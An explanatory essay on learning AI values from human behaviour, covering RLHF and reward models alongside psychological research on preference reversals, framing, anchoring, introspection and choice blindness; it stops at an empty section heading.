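# Shifting preferences, self-models and learning values from human behaviour

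## Preferences, self-models and how machines learn from people

Value learning means using data about what people do and say to infer what an AI system should aim for. The data include what people buy, which of two answers they rate higher, and what they say they want. Researchers take this approach because, as Lambert (2025) argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write complex human values down as a single function for a machine to optimise. How well this can work depends on what people's wants are like and how closely their behaviour and self-descriptions match those wants.

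A woman who calls herself careful with money compares prices per kilo at the supermarket, buys the shop's own brand and puts things back. On holiday she takes taxis, orders a second bottle and doesn't look at the bill. Somebody who watched her for a year could draw several conclusions about what she wants, all consistent with her receipts. Perhaps she wants to save, and the holiday is a lapse. Perhaps she wants the holiday, and she saves on groceries to afford it. She may want different things in different places, or she may want to think of herself as thrifty and find groceries the least painful place to economise.

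### Preference and utility

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another, whether or not the person ever gets to choose between them. A person's revealed preference is the ranking an observer attributes to her based on her choices, and her stated preference is the ranking she reports when asked. For the careful spender, the two agree in the supermarket but differ in the restaurant, where she would still say that she prefers saving.

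Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person ranks higher. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the appeal of this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Mathematicians have proved that such a function can represent any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality. The best-known proof is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, from 1944. One axiom is that the person can compare any two outcomes. Another is transitivity, which means that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. Somebody who obeys the axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of her utility function, so an observer could in principle infer the function from her choices.

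Whether the careful spender has a utility function depends on how finely the observer describes outcomes. If "dinner for 40 euros" is one outcome, no function fits, because she ranks it below keeping the money in March and above it in August. If dinner at home in March and dinner by the sea in August are separate outcomes, a function fits easily. But with fine enough descriptions, a function will fit almost anything she does, and it will be of little use for predicting how she would behave at a friend's wedding.

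### The self-model and three kinds of coherence

"I am careful with money" is part of her self-model, her representation of her own traits, motives and values, which she uses to explain and predict her behaviour. People who ask whether a self-model is coherent can mean three things.

- **Consistency** is the absence of contradictions within the model. Her one sentence contradicts nothing. If she also thinks of herself as someone who never counts the cost of a good time, she has a conflict to sort out.
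- **Accuracy** is fit with behaviour. Her sentence is accurate about groceries and wrong about taxis.
- **Stability** is persistence over time. If she said the same at twenty-five and says it again in September, with the credit card bill in front of her, her model is stable, however badly it fits August.

These properties can conflict. Suppose the bill shocks her into revising her self-description to "careful except on holiday". Her self-model becomes more accurate but less stable. If she had instead explained the holiday away as an exception, her model would have stayed stable and consistent, but it would predict her behaviour next August no better than it did this August.

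### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number that the designer attaches to situations and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed agent acts optimally, without mistakes. Later work mostly relaxes this assumption to "noisily rational" choice. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she takes the best option more reliably. If the engineer sets β high for the careful spender, the program has to find a reward function under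 which the own-brand pasta and the taxis are both right, but if the engineer sets it low, the program can treat two weeks in August as error.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone to demonstrate the behaviour, but people can recognise many behaviours they can't perform, such as steering a robot with many joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare behaviours instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. With 30 minutes to five hours of this work per task, the program learned most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in the study without access to the true score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback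 (RLHF), which means training a model on a reward score fitted to human comparisons or ratings.

OpenAI later used it to turn GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text from the internet, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process, which had three steps and involved about 40 contractors.

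1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number.
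3. The language model then answered some 31,000 further prompts, with no human in the loop. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1 guarded against answers that exploit flaws in the score.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert describes it as the stage that handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, developers add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Many teams also use other AI models to make some or all of the comparisons, and the balance of human and machine judgements behind the leading models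 is not public.

A contractor's ranking is an answer to a question, so it is a stated preference. Some companies also collect data closer to revealed preferences. Companies that make image generators, such as Midjourney, show users several pictures and train on the ones they pick for their own use.

### What the reward score assumes about the rater

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

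P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula is the same noisily rational rule, applied to two options with β set to one. Lambert notes that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, since they depend only on the difference between scores. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and a comparison shows which answer the rater liked better but not whether either was good.

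Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the original idea treats a chess player's ability as fixed and only the game as random. Applied to a person comparing answers, this means each answer has a fixed worth to her, and her verdict on a given day is a noisy measurement of it. If she reverses her verdict because she has changed her mind, the model can only treat the reversal as noise.

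*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some further assumptions: there are no ties, rankings are transitive, an option's score doesn't depend on what else was on offer, and every quality of an answer can be combined into one number. Practitioners have relaxed a few of these. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips equally good and split the credit between them. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is plainly better, whereas under the original formula the error rate falls toward zero as the gap grows. They excluded pairs that a rater said she could not compare. This was sensible for training a robot, but it removed the answers that would count against the idea that she ranks everything on one scale.

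Suppose the careful spender takes the cheaper option in 90 of 100 choices at the supermarket and in 20 of 100 on holiday. Fitting the formula to the supermarket choices alone gives "cheaper" a lead of about 2.2 points, and fitting it to the holiday choices alone gives a deficit of about 1.4. Fitting one fixed score to all 200 choices gives a lead of 0.2, which is close to indifference, even though she has a clear preference in both places. A real reward model can do better because it scores an answer for a given prompt, and the prompt may mention that she is on holiday. It treats the effects of anything the prompt leaves out as noise. Lambert gives the example of a rater whose preferences shift over a long series of comparisons, each of which the model treats as independent.

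The usual practice pools judgments from different people as well as from different occasions. Any two of the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, and one reward model was used for all of them. They also had to guess from a written prompt what its author had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", chiefly the labelers and the researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth, because raters work under instructions and time pressure, and within a particular culture.

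### How alignment research defines values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, but most of it doesn't say what values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment using a fixed list of questions. Of these papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 91% don't mention whose values the system should follow. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, while 9% start from principles. About 90% treat values as measurable, 87% use some form of utility maximisation, and 53% treat values as static.

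The way the reviewers chose papers affects how well their results represent the field. They started with four highly cited works, including the two by Christiano and by Ouyang described above, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They then worked down the list by citation count, keeping the papers that seriously discuss values. Three of the four starting works have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sample was likely to favour preferences. Smart and colleagues themselves find the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into RLHF.

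The reviewers also disagreed on some questions. Two readers of the same paper gave the same answer 89% of the time on whether it treats values as measurable and 86% of the time on preferences versus principles. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, and 51% on static versus dynamic values, which is hardly better than chance. (The review reports overall agreement of about 85%, but its figures for the separate questions average closer to 70%.) The finding that preferences stand in for values is therefore fairly secure for these papers, but the finding about static values is weak.

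Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already named this outlook "preferentist" and criticized it. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, which sometimes can't be traded off against each other on a single scale, and that a reward function represents only the resulting preferences.

### The argument against readable goals

Doubts of this sort combine into an argument that, if it works, undermines value learning altogether.

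1. Value learning needs a target that human data reveal.
2. People's choices shift with context.
3. People's reports about themselves are interpretations, and giving them can change what they describe.
4. Some behaviour expresses tendencies that the person disavows.
5. Behaviour alone does not separate a person's goals from her mistakes.
6. So nobody can read stable goals off human data.

Each of these steps is disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reject the demand for a target in people's preferences. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate. Researchers agree that choices shift, but dispute whether the careful spender assembles a preference on the spot or has a steady one that already takes the setting into account. The claim about self-reports divides those who think people mostly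 know their own reasons from those who think people mostly infer them. Psychologists disagree about what indirect measures of disavowed tendencies detect, and philosophers disagree about whether a tendency that someone rejects is any less her own.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) give a mathematical proof of the claim about goals and mistakes. The disagreement is over how modest an extra assumption about human error would be enough to avoid the result.

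Someone could accept all five premises and still challenge the conclusion. An observer might be able to infer goals by combining several kinds of data, even if no single kind reveals them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer models of value, meant to let a system distinguish a person's enduring values from her fleeting preferences. This proposal assumes that people have enduring values. A goal also doesn't have to last a lifetime to be worth inferring. If someone wants help with next month's budget, a goal that lasts until the end of that month may be stable enough.

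## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

An observer can try to find out which of two things someone prefers by letting her choose between them or by asking what each is worth to her. If she already has a preference, both methods should reveal it. In 1971 two psychologists described pairs of bets for which the two methods tend to give opposite answers.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

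Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets with the same or nearly the same expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. One bet in each pair, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest win. The other, the $ bet, offered a lower probability of a much larger one. This was one of the pairs:

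- **P bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1 (expected value $3.95)
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2 (expected value $3.94)

The students first looked at each pair of bets and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had picked the P bet about half the time. Yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had picked the P bet. The opposite reversal, picking the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

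Suppose a student picks the P bet from the pair above and then sets prices as the average student did, asking 7 cents less than the expected value for the P bet and $3.56 more for the $ bet. Her answers commit her to four claims:

1. She prefers the P bet to the $ bet.
2. The $ bet is worth the same to her as $7.50.
3. She prefers $7.50 to $3.88.
4. The P bet is worth the same to her as $3.88.

The last three together imply that she prefers the $ bet to the P bet, which contradicts the first. Her ranking is circular, so it violates transitivity and no utility function can represent it. It could also cost her money, through what economists call a money pump. An experimenter who owns both tickets sells her the $ bet for $7.50, takes it back in exchange for the P bet, which she prefers, and then buys the P bet back for $3.88. He has both tickets again and $3.62 of her money, and he can repeat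 the process.

The circle follows only if her prices and her choices express the same preferences, an assumption known as procedure invariance. That assumption may be false. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested it in 1990 by also letting people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to circular choices. Most came from people who priced the $ bet above a sum they would have taken instead.

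Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested an explanation, which is that a person naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this explanation. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P bet did. The possible loss made no such difference to their prices. The size of the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's affected the prices and had no effect on the choices.

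Hypothetical bets might make people careless, so in a third experiment 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last round counted. Six still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, and five did so in some. The experimenter then interviewed eleven students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after he explained the money pump, and two refused, saying that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino too, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

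In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed explanations that would leave economic theory intact, including weak incentives, confused subjects and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their experiments to rule these out. The reversals still occurred, and among people who chose the P bet they were more common with real stakes than without. That comparison is hard to interpret, because stakes may also affect who chooses the P bet.

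### Changing only the wording

Choosing and pricing are different tasks, which may be why people approach them differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, kept the task the same and changed the description of the options. They asked students to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of 152 chose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% of them took the certain option. Another 155 students read that 400 people will die under the first programme, and that the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of them took the certain option.

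Each student saw only one version, so none gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by the reference point from which people measure outcomes. The wording determines whether people see the outcomes as gains or losses, and they tend to avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses.

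The framing effect is real, although the original study probably overstated its size. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem and a dozen other experiments with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, and found the framing effect at roughly half its original size.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems is less famous but says more about what people want. They asked 150 people to make two decisions at once:

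- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss. In total, the popular combination gives a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people these totals, all 86 chose the better combination. The first group already preferred more money to less but failed to see that this preference applied to their choice.

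### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

People might know their preferences better when they shop than when they consider bets and epidemics, which are unfamiliar. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students wrote whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers could lead to a real purchase, so it was in the students' interest to answer truthfully.

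The social security digits acted as an anchor, an irrelevant number that affects a later estimate. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. But the students largely agreed on which products were worth more. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and as many valued the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

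Ariely and colleagues then switched from keyboards to an annoying high-pitched sound, because the students may simply have been unsure what keyboards cost in shops. The sound has no market price, and people could hear it before they priced it. Some of the 132 participants were asked whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, others were asked about 50 cents, and a third group was given no figure. Then everyone named the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group given no figure. All three groups asked more for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different durations were about the same.

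Another version used sounds ten times as long. People who priced a 600-second sound first valued it at $5.16, while people who had already priced two shorter sounds valued it at $7.15. The second group knew that it had to cost more than the 300-second sound, which they had already priced.

Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the sound experiment in 2014 and found a smaller difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. Results for anchored prices of consumer goods are also mixed. The Many Labs project found strong anchoring, but in estimates of facts, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. An arbitrary number can therefore shift what people say a thing is worth to them, but the threefold difference found for the keyboard is probably not typical.

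### Constructed preferences and three rival accounts

Paul Slovic, who co-authored the experiments on bets, argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference for a question to uncover. They construct one when they choose or are asked, from whatever considerations are then salient. The student with the two bets already wants money and dislikes losing before anyone asks her. But on Slovic's view she has no settled rate for trading a better chance against a bigger prize, and the way she arrives at an answer determines that rate.

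Three other theories could explain shifting answers. The simplest is noise, where she has a fixed preference but makes random errors in expressing it. Charles Plott, the economist who had helped to confirm the reversals, proposed in the 1990s that people discover their preferences. On this view, she has a coherent preference but needs practice, incentives and feedback before her choices reflect it. Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer behaviour, argued in 2008 that some preferences are inherent, meaning that they are stable dispositions which may lie dormant until she meets the right product or task. For example, she could be disposed to love a kind of food she has never tasted.

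The accounts differ in what they predict.

| Account | When the question changes | With practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Answers shift in a predictable direction, towards whatever the new question makes salient | Answers may settle, but the value they settle on depends on where the person started |
| Noise | Answers scatter, and any reversals follow from random error | The average stays the same |
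| Discovery | Beginners' answers shift | Answers converge on one value from any starting point |
| Inherent dispositions | Answers shift only where the person has no strong disposition | Experience of the thing itself reveals a liking that context can hardly change |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the noise account with some algebra. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet, and suppose that errors strike at random, at one rate in choosing and at another in pricing. Write a for the share of answers that favour the P bet in both tasks and d for the share that favour the $ bet in both. Let b be the share where students chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then the error rates cancel out:

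p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. All three experiments gave impossible values like this. If p is set to one half, the closest possible fit, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but in the first experiment one made up 42.5% of the answers and the other 3.1%.

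This rules out simple noise, but noise could still be part of a more complicated explanation. The prize in the $ bet is $16, so an error can raise its price a lot, while a sensible price for the P bet can hardly go above $4. Random errors could therefore push up the prices of $ bets more than those of P bets. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by random choice and the type of response together. But on an account like theirs the question still affects the answer, so an observer can't recover the preference by averaging many answers to one kind of question. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the simpler assumption of random error around a fixed score.

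Evidence from some markets fits the discovery account better. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied reversals in market and non-market settings, with repetition, feedback and financial incentives, and made them less frequent. This fits Plott's view that practice helps people find out what they want. It also fits the possibility that people in a market copy each other, and participants in these auctions adjusted their bids to the market price.

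Ariely and colleagues ran an auction for which the two explanations predict different results. They divided 53 students into groups of six to eight, which bid to hear the annoying sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Some groups had started with a question about 10 cents (the low anchor) and others with a question about a dollar (the high anchor). If the students had been discovering what the sound was worth to them, the bids of all the groups should have drawn closer together over the nine rounds. Instead, bids converged only within each group, at a level that depended on the anchor. For a 60-second sound, the low-anchor groups asked for 67 cents on average and the high-anchor groups for $2.11. Nine rounds in one laboratory session is not much practice, though, and Plott could argue that a longer market would have ended differently.

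Simonson's account fits the agreement about which wine and which keyboard accessory is better. It also fits a result from Ariely and colleagues, who asked people to rank the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus or discovering spoiled milk. The anchor had changed people's prices for the sound, but it had no detectable effect on its rank. However, even the direction of a preference is not always settled in advance. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry and asked others whether they would listen if he paid them. When the students later learned that the reading was free, those who had been asked about paying were keener to attend.

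A dormant disposition is also hard to test. If the student's ranking changes, a defender can always say that the task failed to activate the disposition or that the disposition was weak. The account needs independent evidence of which dispositions are strong, such as evidence that a person's liking for a food predicts what she picks in several quite different tasks. Without that evidence, the account is hard to distinguish from a version of Slovic's view in which people construct their preferences from stable likes and dislikes.

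### Whether the context is part of the option

All of this assumes that the person faced the same options twice. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out in the 1990s that this can be false even when the options look the same. Suppose the fruit bowl at a dinner party reaches a guest with one apple left in it. He takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. His choices formally break a standard consistency condition, which requires that whatever someone picks from a larger menu, he also picks from a smaller menu that still contains it. Sen called such preferences menu-dependent and concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to achieve.

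The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), treats such cases by describing the outcomes more finely. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, since turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. With three outcomes his preferences run in a circle. But staying at home after turning down Rome may be a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. With four outcomes he has an ordinary ranking:

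home instead of Rome > Rome > mountains > home instead of mountains

This seems a fair account of Maurice, but the same reasoning could explain away any inconsistency. The student could say that a P bet she chooses from a pair differs from a P bet she prices on its own, so her four claims don't form a circle. If every difference in circumstances makes a new outcome, nobody ever faces the same options twice, and no set of choices can violate transitivity. Relabelling the bets also wouldn't stop the student from losing $3.62 on each round of the money pump.

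Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a reason to treat the last apple differently, so the guest is consistent. Maurice is consistent if cowardice is a real drawback of staying at home, and otherwise he isn't. The student has no such defence, because being asked for a price gives her no reason to value the ticket more. The last digits of a social security number are also no reason to pay more for wine. The two versions of the disease problem describe the same deaths. The best defence there is that some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case they were comparing different programmes.

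The same test applies to the careful spender on holiday. Dining with friends she rarely sees could justify spending more than she would on dinner at home, but the fact that it is August does not.

Broome's restriction makes consistency a substantive requirement again, but somebody now has to judge which differences justify a preference. That judgement is a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's goal or mistake that behaviour alone cannot establish. A follower of David Hume, who held that reason can't criticise basic desires, would rather leave the judgement to Maurice and count the two ways of staying at home as different if he prefers one to the other. Broome replies that the requirement then rules out almost nothing again, since Maurice can meet it just by having the right preference. Maurice can also never act on that preference. Nobody can offer him a choice between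 staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going to the mountains, because what he turned down depends on what was on offer. An observer could only ask him, and would then have to trust his answer.

### Which preferences are stable

The most stable preferences in these experiments are rankings of options that differ in one obvious respect. People prefer more money to less, a shorter unpleasant noise to a longer one and a better wine to a worse one, and anchors did not change these rankings. But people have to notice the difference, and those who picked the worse pair of gambles did not. Seeing the options side by side helps. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Kahneman and Knetsch in which people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as other people would pay to clean up all of them. The gap between the values given to a small and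 a large amount is much wider when the same person values both. Frederick and Fischhoff found it 2.5 times as wide for ordinary groceries and household goods.

Rates of exchange between unlike things are much less stable. The bets had people trade probability against payout, and the sound experiments had them trade discomfort against money. The instability also appeared without money, when Ariely and colleagues had 59 people choose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People who had first considered one minute of the sound would bear it for up to 82 seconds, on average, to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would bear it for up to 162 seconds. Both groups would put up with more noise to avoid a larger drink.

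How strongly people feel about a choice is a poor guide to whether it will last. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the P bet, the average rating was 3.06 if they later priced that bet higher and 3.10 if they later priced the $ bet higher.

Most of the participants were students choosing between often unfamiliar goods for small stakes, so these experiments are weaker evidence about a person's preferences over her job, her friendships or the coffee she has bought for years. Long habit may make such preferences steadier, partly because people's earlier choices influence their later ones. The experiments also don't show how steady people are when they rate answers for AI training or face the same moral choice again. Finding that out would take repeated measurements of those judgements. For everyday trade-offs, the evidence favours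 a mixture of Slovic's view and Simonson's. People bring fairly stable likes and dislikes to a question, but often work out how much of one thing they would give up for another only when they have to answer. An observer can safely infer from the careful spender's receipts that she would rather pay less for the same pasta, but how much more she would pay for a table by the sea may depend on the first price she sees on the menu.

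## How well people know the reasons for their choices

If asked why she paid extra for the table by the sea, the careful spender would probably mention the view, not the first price on the menu, even if that price had made the others look reasonable. Many philosophers have held that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning that they know their own thoughts and motives directly, as nobody else can. If she has such access, her explanation is better evidence of what she wants than her receipts are. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found cases where people's explanations of their choices are no better than a stranger's guess, and a few where the explanations can't be true.

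### Explaining a choice as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known case. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The researchers found the effect by accident, after an attempt to influence people with the smell of the garments had failed.)

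When people sincerely give a reason that did not produce their choice, psychologists call it confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson found it in several other settings. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which could prompt a particular answer later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students still remembered the word pairs, but they said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

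Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They answer using the same causal theories that an observer would use. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only be applying a general belief about why people enjoy parties, after checking that none of her enemies came.

If this is right, observers should be able to explain a choice as accurately as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts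 would influence their own ratings.

For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports matched the real effects of the five facts almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. The observers' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the women's reports matched the real effects poorly, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the difference to the clear rules people learn about intelligence, such as that good grades are a sign of it. They conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

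These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares only five pairs of group averages, which could hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they picked poorly, since most of the influences they had expected to matter made no difference.

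### Whether the shoppers gave a wrong answer

Suppose a shopper compares pairs of stockings from left to right, and keeps the latest pair whenever she finds no difference between it and the best so far. If she never finds a difference, she will end up with the rightmost pair without having considered its position. In a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks used this possibility to argue that a test of awareness must ask about what the person actually based her decision on, which may not be position. A shopper who denies that position influenced her could therefore be describing her own thinking correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics about the stocking case have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect.

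This defence works if a shopper is reporting only her impression. She may be right that the last pair felt softer, and introspection could not tell her what caused that impression. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, just as the effect of wording in the disease problem showed up only between groups. But "I chose it because it was softer" usually also implies that she would have chosen the same pair from the other end of the table, and for many of the shoppers this must have been false.

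In the 1980s the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a different limit on what people can report. They argued that people can reliably describe what is passing through their attention if they say it aloud while they work or very soon afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say which digits she is carrying. If she is asked why she did something, or about an influence she never attended to, she may guess. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best reviewed 94 studies and found support for part of this. Thinking aloud had no measurable effect on people's performance, but having to explain themselves improved it, so asking people for reasons can change how they think. On this view, a recording of the shopper thinking aloud would show which features she considered, but might not show which of them decided her choice.

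### Swapping the chosen face

The stocking study can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, because some would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could detect such errors in individuals. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the trials, he used a card trick, with a second card hidden behind each photograph, to give the participant the face they had just rejected.

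Choice blindness occurs when people don't notice that the option they are asked to explain is not the one they chose. Estimates of how common it is depend on how researchers count cases.

- **Noticed at once.** Participants showed some sign of noticing in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. This count includes anyone who merely indicated that something had gone wrong.
- **Noticed at once or reported later.** After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped photographs. They also counted correct picks by people who wrongly picked other photographs too. All this brought the total to no more than 26%.
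- **Leaving out trials after the first detection.** People who catch one swap start to look for others. Without those later trials, the rate was significantly lower.

The interview greatly increased the second count, but only one of the added detections came from its opening question about whether anything seemed odd. Unlimited time to choose raised the detection rate, but pairing very different faces instead of similar ones did not.

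Participants explained choices they had not made in much the same way as choices they had made. Raters who didn't know which trials were swapped found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were. Some explanations in the swapped trials must have been false, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, one person who had chosen a blonde woman said he had chosen the woman in the swapped picture for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face. One person holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either woman and were too general to classify.

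Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people normally confabulate even without a trick, since the true and false explanations sounded so similar. But similar wording doesn't show that the explanations came about in the same way. A person can describe a false memory as confidently as a real one. The researchers had also roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many participants may have had only a slight preference, which would make the swap easier to miss. Even so, participants couldn't have chosen a face for a hair colour it didn't have.

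### Swapping moral and political opinions

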